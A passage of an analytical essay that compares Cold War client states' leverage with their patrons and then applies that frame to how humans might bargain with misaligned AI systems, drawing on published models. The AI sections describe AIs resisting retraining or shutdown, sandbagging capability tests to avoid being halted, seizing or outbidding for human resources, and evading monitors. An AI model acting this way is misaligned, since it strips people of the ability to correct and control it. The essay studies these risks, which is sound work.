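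The obvious difference is that Egypt was useful against Iraq just as Pakistan's supply route to Afghanistan was becoming less important. But Pakistan was also building a bomb and was subject to a law with no waiver, while Egypt had a peace treaty with Israel and the support of Israel's friends in Congress. The comparison is consistent with intrinsic value, but these other differences could also explain the outcome. Pakistan's return to favour after 2001 is more persuasive evidence, because by then it had tested a bomb and still had no powerful lobby.

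South Korea and the Philippines are a closer match. Both had open-ended defence treaties with the United States from the early 1950s. Both replaced dictators with elected governments in 1986–87, and many people in both countries resented the American bases. The Pentagon planned for both in the same regional review.

In 1991 the Philippine Senate refused American money for the use of Subic Bay, while South Korea agreed to start paying part of the cost of the American forces on its soil. The threat from North Korea most likely explains the difference. The Philippines faced communist guerrillas, but a foreign naval base was little help against them. A local threat can therefore preserve support by making the client want it more, as well as by giving the patron a reason to provide it. In the invented example, the client's minimum falls below 2, and may turn negative if the client is willing to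 pay.

Comparing South Korea with the Philippines does not hold wealth constant. South Korea was far richer, so it could afford to contribute, and the United States was an important market for its exports. It also had closer command arrangements with the United States. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo made Clark Air Base in the Philippines useless, and South Korea had no equivalent loss.

South and North Korea share a peninsula, and each was the other's main enemy. Comparing them does little to explain why Washington stayed, because they had different patrons and one of these, the Soviet Union, was running out of money. The comparison does show that danger to a client is not enough to keep a patron. By 1991 North Korea was in the weaker position, facing a richer South and an American army, and Moscow still abandoned it.

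China is a more useful comparison with Moscow because, unlike Moscow, it kept supporting North Korea. It had withdrawn its troops in 1958 and had no combined command there, so its institutional ties to North Korea were about as weak as the Soviet Union's. But China shares a long border with North Korea and did not want refugees or American troops at that border. Geography explains this difference better than institutions do, although China's economy was also growing while the Soviet Union's collapsed.

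### Could aid have survived from habit?

Patrons may have continued their support simply because it was already in place. Governments usually start from last year's budget, and aid projects often run for several years on money promised at the start. In the donor regressions described earlier, Boschini and Olofsgård estimate how much of one year's aid carries over into the next, and their coefficient is between about 0.56 and 0.69, depending on the version of the model.

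Suppose a donor had been giving extra aid because of the Soviet threat, and the threat ends. After n years, the share of the extra that remains is bⁿ (strictly, this applies to the logarithm of aid). The time it takes to halve is

ln(0.5) / ln(b)

which is 1.2 years if b is 0.56 and 1.9 years if b is 0.69.

| Years since the reason ended | Share remaining if b = 0.56 | Share remaining if b = 0.69 |
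|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 69% |
| 2 | 31% | 48% |
| 5 | 6% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 2% |

On these figures, habit could have kept aid going through the early 1990s but not until 2000. When the model uses Eastern bloc military spending from two years earlier, the Cold War link is somewhat stronger (0.86 instead of 0.63), so governments may have taken a couple of years to adjust. Even with that delay, most of the adjustment would have happened well before the end of the decade.

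However, the estimates describe the whole aid budgets of 17 donors, and aid to a single client can follow a different pattern. Within the American budget, Egypt's military grant took about 26 years to lose half its purchasing power, and only because of inflation, while aid to Pakistan stopped almost at once.

When Boschini and Olofsgård analysed the United States alone, they found no sign that aid carried over from one year to the next. The estimate was −0.32, with a margin of error of roughly 0.6 either way. This gives no support to the idea that American aid was unusually slow to change. It does not prove that Washington reconsidered its aid from scratch each year, however, because the estimate rests on 27 observations and short series tend to make persistence look weaker than it is.

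### Does Washington ever drop a client?

A slower kind of inertia might still protect particular clients. In *An Agent-Based Model of the Acquisition of U.S. Client States*, Sylvan and Majeski (2003) argue that American officials take on new clients from time to time but do not seem to discard old ones. On their account, Washington acquires clients when an enemy appears in a region, or shortly before or after a major war. Nothing reverses the process, so "even if the enemy vanishes, the client will remain a client", other things being equal. A client usually leaves through a revolution or by choosing to end the relationship.

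Their explanation is partly bureaucratic. American officials learned how to set up and look after clients around the start of the twentieth century, and the method mostly worked. Majeski and Sylvan (2009) build on this in *U.S. Foreign Policy in Perspective* to argue that the means of American policy have been stable for a hundred years, though its ends have not. Pod Academy's *US Foreign Policy in Perspective*, a summary of an interview with Sylvan, adds that the network grew out of the tools policymakers had available and that nobody planned it as a whole.

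The 2003 paper includes a partial list of clients since 1898, with end dates for six of them. Five of those relationships ended in revolution, civil war or conquest (China, Cuba, Ethiopia, South Vietnam and Lebanon). The sixth, with Liberia, ended in the mid-1980s for less clear reasons. None ended after 1989, which appears to support the argument, though the list is a draft and Sylvan and Majeski had few sources for most of the 1980s. The list also gives no end date for Iran, which became an American enemy after its 1979 revolution, or for Laos, where communists took power in 1975.

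A bigger problem with using the argument to explain who kept support is that Sylvan and Majeski define a client by oversight. Washington treats the survival of the client's type of regime as its own concern and monitors the country's internal affairs, and the client's leaders accept this. By that definition, the United States had at least 60 clients in 2003, including Sweden, and Pakistan had been one continuously since 1954. But Pakistan lost nearly all its American aid in the 1990s, so a state can evidently remain a client in this sense with almost no aid.

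Zaire is not on the list, but it is harder to reconcile with the argument. Western governments stopped most of Mobutu's aid several years before rebels overthrew him, which looks like discarding a client.

The Philippines fits Sylvan and Majeski's model better. Its Senate ended the bases agreement, and later governments invited American troops back, which the model allows for. Their argument may be most useful for explaining such returns. Washington could resume large payments to Pakistan within months of September 2001 partly because its diplomats and officers already knew whom to deal with. Such contacts may not be essential, though, since Russia returned to North Korea in 2024 without many of them.

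### Was the rivalry replaced?

If habit doesn't explain why these clients kept American support, perhaps Washington soon had new reasons to provide it. Iraq invaded Kuwait while the Cold War was still ending, and in 1991 Washington halted its troop withdrawal from South Korea because of the North's nuclear programme. Washington was also taking on new clients. According to Sylvan and Majeski, Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman and Djibouti became clients in 1991–92, just after the war with Iraq, and Uganda and Bosnia did so in 1994.

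Terrorism then became a reason for aid almost everywhere. According to Boschini and Olofsgård, American aid related to terrorism rose by around $3.3 billion in the 2002 budget, equal to about a fifth of all American foreign aid two years earlier. Wang estimates that, allowing for other differences, a recipient got about 38% more military aid after 2001 than before. But the estimate falls to about 16% and is no longer statistically significant when the model lets some recipients bargain better than others.

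This explanation fits the timing for Pakistan and the Philippines, which both regained support after a new threat appeared nearby. It also explains why Washington kept its regional network when there was no single global enemy. But China became a threat too late to account for support in the 1990s, so the explanation has to rely on local enemies for that decade.

Egypt is the weak point in the replacement-enemy explanation. If Washington had been paying Egypt mainly for help against Iraq, the fall of Saddam Hussein in 2003 should have reduced the aid, yet the grant stayed at $1.3 billion. Terrorism could have replaced Iraq as the enemy, but the explanation is difficult to test if another enemy can always be added. It would be more convincing if clients lost support when a replacement enemy disappeared, as El Salvador did when its civil war ended.

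Iraq gave Washington a reason to want Egypt's help, and North Korea gave it a reason to defend South Korea. These new enemies could make a client valuable again, but unlike the Soviet Union, they weren't offering to become its patron, so they didn't restore its option of switching sides.

### What leverage did the survivors keep?

Lawyers, Guns & Money's *client states* (2010) argues that Washington became somewhat less willing to make concessions as the threat of defection waned. The post also points out that earlier defections, including China's and Egypt's, had not upset the balance of power, although both superpowers acted as if the next one would. If so, clients' leverage during the Cold War came more from their patrons' fear of defection than from the harm a defection would have done, and it could have disappeared quickly once that fear faded.

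Between 1990 and 1992, when the Soviet Union was bankrupt or gone, Egypt got debt relief, Israel got loan guarantees and Taiwan got F-16s. These terms don't show a sudden collapse in the leverage of clients that kept their patron's support.

Each client had some source of leverage to replace the threat of turning to the Soviet Union. Egypt had leverage because Washington wanted Arab troops in Saudi Arabia before the war with Iraq began. Taiwan had a French offer to sell it arms, and President Bush needed votes in Texas. Israel had supporters in Congress, though Bush still made it wait for loan guarantees. These correspond to different routes to influence in Keohane's account of small allies, and only formal bargaining depends much on the threat of defection. But most of these sources of leverage were temporary. Washington no longer needed Egypt's help against Iraq in Kuwait once the country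 was liberated, and France stopped selling arms to Taiwan in 1994.

Their later terms were mostly worse. Egypt's grant lost two-thirds of its value to inflation, and Egypt lost the right to buy weapons on credit. South Korea and Taiwan both promised large investments, but South Korea was also paying far more for American troops, and Taiwan was still waiting for arms. Israel did best because its military aid roughly kept up with inflation, but eventually it too was negotiating an end to its grants.

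All four clients kept some leverage, but on the whole they lost more of it than of their support. South Korea refused the largest American demand for payment and twice got Washington to delay the transfer of wartime command. Egypt bought Russian and French weapons when American deliveries stopped, and got those deliveries resumed without restoring civilian rule. Taiwan obtained favourable tariff treatment for its chips. How much leverage the clients lost is uncertain, because richer clients would probably have had to pay more anyway.

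Wang's figures suggest that bargaining was uneven across all recipients of American military aid between 1992 and 2011. In a quarter of the deals, the recipient got at least 28% more than the baseline predicted for a country like it, and in another quarter it got at least 31% less. Recipients that hosted more American troops or imported more from the United States tended to do better, while democracies bargained worse, although their concessions seemed to be worth more to Washington. This only partly agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, who expect democratic leaders to hold out for a higher price.

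Wang's baseline leaves out factors such as Egypt's peace treaty and Israel's lobby, so a country that gets more aid for these reasons will look like a skilful negotiator. The results also cover only military aid, so they miss South Korea's main bargain, which was over how much it paid towards the American troops on its soil. It hosted one of the largest American garrisons in the world, and by Wang's results should have bargained well, but it ended up paying more.

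A client can also gain leverage from its own weakness. Sylvan and Majeski note that a patron's concern for the survival of a client's regime may help the client blackmail the patron. An Egyptian government can warn that bankruptcy or revolution would endanger the peace with Israel, and this threat doesn't require a rival patron such as Russia. It works better for a poor government than for a rich, stable one, which may be part of why Egypt still receives grants while South Korea pays.

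The return of a great-power rival has not restored the leverage of South Korea or Taiwan. Washington made some of its heaviest demands on both in 2025 and 2026, when it regarded China as its main competitor. Donald Trump pressed Japan and the European Union for similar investments, so the demands were not aimed only at clients. Still, the first section's example suggests that a new rival would increase a client's leverage.

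The example assumes that the client could accept the rival's offer. Taiwan's government can't realistically do so, because China's offer would mean the end of its self-rule. South Korea could move closer to China, but China is the treaty ally of North Korea, which threatens it. In the example's terms, the patron may still lose 8 if the client comes under the rival's control. But a client that would never join the rival willingly can't use that loss as a threat, so the patron needs to offer little more than the client's minimum of 2.

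## Could humans still bargain with AI systems that had stopped competing?

Cold War clients gained from having two patrons bid for them, and people could one day gain from competition between advanced AI systems in a similar way. A misaligned AI system is one that pursues goals its makers and users do not want. If several such systems competed for power, each might pay humans for labour, electricity or chips, and pay extra to keep these from its rivals. The competition could then end because the systems merged, agreed to cooperate or were defeated by one of the others. Like the clients of 1991, humans would have no second bidder. Any remaining leverage would have to come from their usefulness to the AI or their ability to harm it. Nobody has observed such a contest, so the evidence consists of theoretical models and arguments about them.

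### How much would an AI concede?

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines when humans would be at least as well off as they were before AI. The model treats all humans as one party and, for most purposes, all AI systems as another. The two parties divide one unit of resources. Saying that the AI wants something means only that it reliably acts as if it did.

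| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | Humans' share of the resources; the AI gets 1 − x |
| s | How productive resources are in human hands, which was 1 before AI |
| κ | Capability: how much of its goal the AI achieves per unit of resources |
| θ | Independence: the share of its output that the AI could still produce without human cooperation |
| γ | The cost humans can impose if bargaining fails, as a share of the AI's full output |
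| α | Alignment: how much weight the AI gives to human welfare, from 0 to 1 |

The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources humans hold and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before AI, both were 1, so the payoff was about 0.63. If AI raises s to 4, humans get the same payoff from a quarter of the resources, because 4 × 0.25 is also 1.

An AI that does not care about humans will concede that quarter only if it gains by doing so. With human cooperation, it keeps 0.75 of the resources and produces 0.75κ. Without humans, it could use all the resources but would produce only θκ. It therefore agrees only if its independence is below 0.75. (This assumes that a quarter is also enough to keep people working and their institutions running. If that took more, the limit on independence would be lower.)

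The cost humans can impose makes the AI's alternative worse. In general, the AI will concede any share below 1 − θ + γ.

| Independence (θ) | Cost humans can impose (γ) | Limit on the human share | Is a quarter possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.20 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | No |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | Yes |

Capability does not appear in the limit, because it multiplies what the AI gets with humans and what it gets without them by the same factor. But it does affect γ, the share of the AI's output that humans can destroy. If humans can destroy 30 units, γ is 0.3 when the AI could produce 100 units, but only 0.03 when it could produce 1,000. A threat that protects humans today may therefore stop working even if they can still carry it out just as well.

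An AI that concedes a quarter only because of such a threat would be better off without humans, so Mohseni does not count this as mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides. It could still be acceptable to humans, much as a client might not care whether its patron's support came from friendship or from fear of the consequences of stopping.

These limits are the most the AI would accept, and the bargain may give humans much less. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of parameters, and in 62% of them there was a share that benefited both sides without any alignment. But the two sides agreed on such a share in only 37%, mainly because the AI often had more bargaining power. These percentages depend on the ranges of values tested, so they are not estimates of how likely a good outcome is.

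### What would humans lose when the competition ended?

Competition between AI systems would help humans get closer to the limit. Mohseni supposes that two or more AIs bid for human cooperation and that humans can work with only one. The winner produces κ(1 − x) and each loser produces κθ, so each AI is willing to raise the human share, x, to 1 − θ but no higher. At that share, humans receive the full value of their cooperation, and the winner is no better off than the losers. If the AIs are fully independent, human cooperation is worth nothing to any of them.

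The model can also show what would happen if the bidders merged. In the table below, independence is 0.5, resources are four times as productive as before AI, and humans would lose half their pre-AI payoff if bargaining failed. Keeping people productive takes 5% of the resources.

| Situation | Human share | Human payoff (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Several AIs compete | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| One AI, with bargaining power equal to humans' | 0.26 | 0.65 |
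| One AI, with all the bargaining power | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Humans are equally useful in all three cases. In the last one, the AI still gives them resources, but no more than they would get if talks broke down, so they end up with half of what they had before AI. South Korea and Taiwan experienced a milder version of this when they kept American support on worse terms.

Mohseni's treatment of competition leaves out denial value, which is what a patron gains by keeping a client away from its rival. A losing AI there gets the same payoff, κθ, whether humans work for its rival or for nobody.

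The model can also include denial value, the further fraction d of its full output that an AI loses if a rival gets the humans' help and uses it against the AI. The AI would then bid up to 1 − θ + d. If θ is 0.8 and d is 0.1, the limit rises from 0.20 to 0.30, and humans can get the quarter they need. When the AIs merge, d falls to zero and the limit returns to 0.20, which leaves humans worse off than before AI even though the value of their work hasn't changed.

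Denial value would probably also shrink as AI systems became more independent. If an AI can do without humans, its rivals presumably can too, and human help would add little to their output. That help might still matter in a close contest, where a small advantage can decide the outcome. The Cold War model in the first section similarly predicts the highest payments where the superpowers are evenly matched.

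Humans might never have a second bidder. Mohseni notes that AIs may bargain as a single party if they are copies of one model or if one developer runs them.

Competition could also harm humans by favouring the AIs that give them least. Suppose AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants give a quarter of their resources to humans, and misaligned ones give nothing. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 40% of their resources, misaligned variants lose 20% on average. Aligned variants give away 25%, so the misaligned ones spread faster. A merger could stop this. Humans might therefore do better with one well-aligned AI than with many competing ones, but they would be in a very weak position if the single AI were misaligned.

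### Why a strong AI might not take everything

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) is more optimistic about an AI with no rivals. Thompson imagines a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that needs zinc to make paperclips. Humans own the zinc. The AI gives no weight to their welfare and will buy or steal the zinc, whichever better serves its goal.

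If humans can punish theft, an AI may prefer buying to stealing. But the threat works only if punishing the AI would harm humans less than tolerating the theft. This adds a condition to Mohseni's account of the damage humans can do, because they may be able to do it but unwilling to. Shutting down a power grid, for example, might stop an AI but harm people more than the theft would.

Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish. If it has equally strong rivals, humans can move some of their production to a rival's territory when it steals from them, so the AI may take only a little in order to keep them. If it has no rivals, humans can't leave, but they will have little reason to produce a surplus once the AI has taken everything, so it may choose to tax them instead. The idea comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a country has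 a stake in its prosperity.

Let S be what the AI gains by taking everything now, s what it can take in each later period after doing so, and T what it gets in each period by taxing. The AI taxes if its discount factor, the value it places on income one period from now relative to income today, is at least

(S − T) / (S − s)

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, this comes to 60/90, or about 0.67. Thompson expects an AI to be more patient than that, because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself. Some researchers have proposed designing AIs to care only about the short term, so that they have less reason to seek power. Thompson warns that such a design could make a powerful AI more likely to take everything at once.

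The same formula applies whether or not the AI has rivals, since theft reduces its later income in both cases. The tax could well be higher without rivals, because the AI would only have to leave humans enough to keep them producing, rather than enough to make them stay.

Thompson's hardest case is an AI that deals with humans only once and so has no stake in their future output. Humans can then produce just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more of a good, such as zinc, it has to pay in advance. The idea comes from Peter Leeson's model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa, where people faced much stronger raiders.

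The AI pays before it receives the zinc, so it will trade only if it is patient enough. If trade is worth E to it and ignoring humans is worth I, its discount factor must be at least I/E. With E at 50 and I at 40, the minimum is 0.8. If the AI is less patient than that, it ignores humans, who are left with very little.

### What divides the two models

Thompson's trade on credit works only if the AI gets more from trading with humans (E) than from ignoring them (I). Thompson argues that humans would remain useful because of comparative advantage. Even an AI that mines zinc better than humans do may have more valuable uses for its computing power, such as designing new machines. It then gains by leaving the mining to people, whose time has fewer good uses.

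Mohseni agrees that comparative advantage would make an AI's independence less than 1. But humans also use resources, and the AI gains from keeping them well off only if their contribution is worth more than their share. To compare the two models, suppose that trade leaves the AI with 0.75 of its full output, while ignoring humans leaves it with θ, its independence. Thompson's condition then requires a discount factor of at least θ/0.75. This minimum is 0.8 if independence is 0.6, and 0.96 if independence is 0.72. Once independence reaches 0.75, even a perfectly patient AI gains nothing from the trade.

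This comparison is only approximate, because an AI that does without humans has all the resources in Mohseni's model, while Thompson's AI leaves humans with theirs. Thompson's AI can take the zinc, but it cannot take over the mine and run it with robots. This difference is important because, if it could, a human refusal to produce might give it a reason to do so.

Patience might not protect humans from being replaced, because it makes an AI more willing to invest in a better source of income as well as to preserve an existing one. Suppose machines that would replace human miners cost 100 and would save the AI 10 a year. Ignoring interest, the savings would cover the cost after ten years, so an AI that planned further ahead than that would build the machines, while a short-sighted one would keep the humans.

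Horses are a discouraging precedent. Mohseni points out that the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. The animals could still pull as much as before, but for most owners their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them. Unlike horses, humans can own property, organise and fight back, but these advantages help only if the AI cannot easily overcome them.

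Withholding production also requires humans to act together, since any group that refused to take part could sell to the AI. In Thompson's credit model, the AI cannot force people to work, but Thompson considers enslavement elsewhere and argues that a patient AI would feed, treat and educate its slaves if this increased their output.

Thompson and Mohseni also judge outcomes differently, since Thompson asks whether humans can avoid losing everything and Mohseni asks whether they will be better off than before AI. Both could therefore be right about an AI that still needed humans but had all the bargaining power. It might leave people alive and productive with half of what they once had. Their real disagreement is about whether AI will keep needing humans enough to make leaving them even that much worthwhile.

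### Could legal rights protect humans?

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which companies already have. The purpose is to protect humans by giving AIs a reason to keep the peace.

Under current law, AI systems are the property of the companies that make them. A company that finds its AI has different goals from its own will want to retrain it or switch it off, and an AI that expects this has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

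Humans and AIs cannot escape conflict by signing a peace agreement, because once one side had destroyed the other, nobody would be left to enforce it. Giving AIs a right not to be switched off would not be enough either. Humans could not credibly promise to respect that right as AIs became more powerful, and it would benefit AIs mostly by making humans worse off.

Small trades are easier to enforce and benefit both sides. For example, humans might offer computing power in return for a cure for a disease. After many such trades, each side would lose future profits by attacking the other. AIs would also have property that a court could take, so the threat of punishment could influence them as it does a company.

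How well this works depends on how much the trade is worth. An AI that could gain 10 once by destroying the other side, or 1 a year by trading with it, should keep trading if it expects the trade to last more than ten years (again ignoring interest). If its gain from trade falls to 0.1 a year, it would have to expect the trade to last more than a hundred years.

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to moderately powerful AIs, which they define as roughly human-level. They accept that the most powerful systems "may simply not need anything from humans". But they expect comparative advantage to keep humans useful to AIs for longer than many people think, so on this question they are closer to Thompson than to Mohseni.

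Laws also need to be enforced. Mohseni argues that once humans have lost their leverage, enforcement must come from either another AI, which would have to care about humans, or a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a kind of alignment. If all the AI systems had merged or agreed to act together, no independent AI would be left to enforce the law.

Humans might do better to settle the terms early, while they could still stop AI development. But an AI whose power is growing may be unable to credibly promise to keep them. In Mohseni's model, humans who foresee a worse deal may halt development even though a different deal would leave both sides better off. In one example, the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100 between two rounds of bargaining. Humans halt development wastefully in 65% of the possible later situations if the AI has no alignment, and in 86% if its alignment is 0.8. The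 share rises at first because a more aligned AI gives humans a better deal in the first round, so they have more to lose by going on. The wasteful halts disappear once alignment is above about 0.995.

Humans would also have to know when to halt an AI. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI may benefit from deliberately doing badly on tests of its ability. Mohseni finds that aligned AIs can have this incentive too, so catching an AI underperforming on purpose would not show that it was misaligned.

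### Would an AI that needed nothing leave humans alone?

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) supports Salib and Goldstein's proposal. A critic commenting on the essay argued that AIs could all gain by agreeing among themselves to take what humans own. Humans might offer a deal that was better for the AIs than war, but the critic thought it would amount to extortion. The terms would also get worse for humans over time, as they had less to offer and war became less risky for the AIs.

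Barnett replied that AIs would have less reason to harm humans as humans became less important. People in modern societies have no reason to fight hunter-gatherers, who almost never interfere with their goals. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, the rest of us might have a reason to oppose them. By the same reasoning, an AI might have reason to fight humans only if they could switch it off.

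This is a good argument against the idea that a dominant AI would attack humans out of fear, but it does less to show that humans would keep what they have. Hunter-gatherers have lost most of their land, often to farmers and ranchers who wanted it and did not consider its inhabitants a threat. Barnett also discusses wild animals, which people often kill by clearing forests, but doubts AIs would treat humans the same way. Barnett expects humans could at least have a comfortable retirement, because AIs would make the economy so much more productive, but admits not having fully defended this view.

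Mohseni partly agrees. If an AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from humans, humans can be as well off as before even if bargaining fails. But an AI could make humans poorer without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. Whether it would want to outbid them depends on how much of these resources it can use.

Mohseni assumes that an AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that as the AI becomes more capable, the value it places on an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to the value humans place on that unit. This would be true of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, but not of one that wants a fixed number and can be sure it has made them.

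If the premise is true, a fully independent AI has to care about humans a great deal before it will leave them enough. By giving up a quarter of the resources, it loses 0.25κ of its own output and gives humans a payoff of 0.63. If humans have no way to impose costs on it, its alignment must be at least

0.25κ / (0.25κ + 0.63)

That is the minimum under any method of bargaining. The last column below gives the requirement when the AI has all the bargaining power.

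| Capability (κ) | Minimum alignment | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

An alignment of 0.98 has no fixed meaning, because the number depends on the units the model uses for human welfare and the AI's output. But in any fixed units, the required alignment approaches 1, or perfect alignment, as capability grows.

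Economic growth could prevent that rise. Suppose resources in human hands become 40 times as productive as before AI, instead of four times, while capability rises from 10 to 100. Humans then need only a fortieth of the resources, and the minimum alignment stays at 0.80. The premise would then be false, because resources would gain value for humans as fast as for the AI. Mohseni accepts that this is possible but points out that people need some land, food and energy however good their technology becomes.

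Mohseni also tested the model with satiable goals, whose value does not grow with capability. Among the cases where independence, bargaining power and humans' losses from conflict were all high, the median required alignment was 0.51, compared with 0.98 for goals whose value did grow. A satiable AI would therefore be much safer for humans, but in many of these cases it would still have to care about them somewhat.

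Even an AI with modest goals might not let humans change them. Mohseni considers people who value being able to correct the AI as well as what they consume. Suppose this control makes up a quarter of their welfare, and full control would give them a 50% chance of successfully correcting the AI. If the AI has all the bargaining power and expects to achieve its goal completely when left alone, it will accept their control only if its alignment is at least 0.67. If the chance of correction is 90%, the minimum rises to 0.78, because the AI has more to lose when correction is more likely to succeed.

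## Which human assets might keep their worth?

Mohseni's model reduces what people bring to a bargain with an AI to three numbers: how much the AI depends on them, how much they could harm it, and how much it cares about them. The assets behind these numbers range from power stations to property law, and some would lose their worth sooner than others. Most resemble something that protected a Cold War client.

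| Human asset | Cold War counterpart | What would wear it away | Does its worth need rivalry among AI systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour, factories and power supply | Bases and canals | AI and robots that do the same work | No, but rivalry raises the price |
| Control of chips and data centres | A chokepoint, such as Taiwan's chip factories | Another source of chips | No, but rivalry raises the price |
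| Law, property and contracts | Institutionalized alliances | The loss of an enforcer | It may need separate AIs, though not hostile ones |
| Care for humans | A lobby | AIs that care less and grow faster | No, and rivalry may weaken it |
| The ability to impose costs | None among the four survivors | Growth in what AI can produce | No, but a rival makes each loss more serious |

### Labour, factories and power supply

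The US Navy could move its repair work from Subic Bay to other ports, but it had no good substitute for the Suez Canal. Similarly, human labour and the factories and power stations that people run would keep their worth only while AI systems needed them and could not get the same thing elsewhere.

Mohseni collects several arguments that people will stay needed. Noah Smith, an economics writer, thinks most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the total amount of AI is limited. He makes an exception for a world in which AI can turn energy into more computing, since it might then be profitable to starve people and use the energy for AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects people to keep an advantage because people care about other people. That preference could keep nurses and musicians in work because their customers would be human, but it would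 give them no bargaining power with an AI that didn't share it.

AI companies' own figures show that they still need people for AI research, though for a shrinking part of it. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of how much of this work Claude does, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that it completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised (AL4). In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts of a task under close human direction (AL3). None of the work measured had reached AL5.

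OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from the same month, reports that the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of their own. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps.) But among the tasks agents completed successfully that would have taken a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention. Agents did very little of the high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

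The hours AI agents work are a poor measure of their independence. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, by August agents directed by Anthropic's employees were working six times as many hours as the employees, but spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the sixfold figure includes the waiting, the agents' active hours were about 1.2 times the employees' hours. Some of the waiting may have occurred because employees opened more sessions than they could follow.

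For leverage, the important question is how much AI could produce if people stopped working altogether. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, helps explain why the answer can differ so much from AI's share of the work. If people do a fraction f of a job at their old speed and AI does the rest k times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

If people do a tenth of the work (f = 0.1) and AI does the rest 12 times faster (k = 12), the whole job gets done 5.7 times faster. However fast the AI becomes, that factor can't exceed 10. Human review of code became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. People who do a tenth of the work can therefore hold up all of it. AI's independence could stay low until machines take over that last tenth, and then rise very quickly.

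METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research from the inside. It found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and it attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very uncertain about that estimate (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). People still ran the research, mostly using AI as an assistant, but METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon" (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Outsiders can't check these findings well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)).

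All these figures describe work people do at computers. Mohseni names two developments that would end AI's dependence on people: AI that can do all human work, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. Machines already carry silicon wafers around chip factories, but people build the factories, repair the equipment, mine the raw materials and maintain the power lines. Physical work may therefore stay valuable longer than research, unless automated research soon produces much better robots. Some economists also expect new kinds of human work to keep appearing, in which case the dependence might never end.

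People could end AI's dependence on them sooner by selling it their help. A company that builds robots for an AI earns money today but makes its own workers less necessary later. If it refuses, another company may take the contract. TSMC's factories in Arizona similarly make the United States less dependent on Taiwan.

### Who profits from a chokepoint?

An AI can depend heavily on an input without its suppliers gaining much. Suppose an AI gains 50 from a supply of electricity, and either of two towns could provide all of it at a cost of 10. If one town asks for 40, the other can ask for 39, and they will undercut each other until the price is barely above 10. If they agree to sell jointly, they can hold out for anything up to 50. Mohseni proves more generally that when an AI can buy the same input from any of several identical groups, the group that supplies it gets only what it would have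 had without a deal, however much the AI needs the input.

Most workers are in this position because an employer can usually replace one with another. They could in theory form a worldwide union, but each would gain by defying it. The few people AI companies can't yet replace are also becoming a more select group. Junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires, though the total number of technical hires grew, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

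Control of advanced chips is much closer to a true chokepoint, since few companies can make them or the machines that produce them. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues examined how governments could use control of chips and data centres to govern AI. Mohseni agrees that such control would preserve leverage over AI, but points out that the leverage would belong to whoever had the control rather than to people in general.

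Mohseni illustrates this with a small elite that controls what the AI depends on. Even if the AI doesn't care about humans at all, the elite stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent. The rest of the population needs a well-aligned AI much earlier. But the population also has less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict, so control of the chokepoint isn't the only difference between the two groups.

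An average can hide such a result. Suppose ten people each had 10 units of wealth before AI. Afterwards, the one who controls the chips has 60 and the others have 6 each. The average rises to 11.4, but nine of the ten are worse off. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith saw a similar division in foreign aid, where a client's leader could profit from a deal that harmed the client's citizens.

A chokepoint on new chips would also take time to work. An AI's existing chips could run for years, giving it time to look for another supplier or learn to make its own. Cutting off electricity would stop the chips at once, but there are many ways to generate electricity, so it is harder for one group to control.

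The holder could also give up control without losing ownership. A company might let AI systems run its factories and negotiate its contracts because they do it better. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how many reasonable choices like this could together weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions and change objectives. People might remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose their influence over civilisation's direction. They would be like a Cold War client that still received support but had lost its leverage.

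An AI with no rivals would still need the chips, so a chokepoint would be valuable even without competition. But with only one possible customer, its holder could no longer threaten to sell to another.

### Why have institutions served people?

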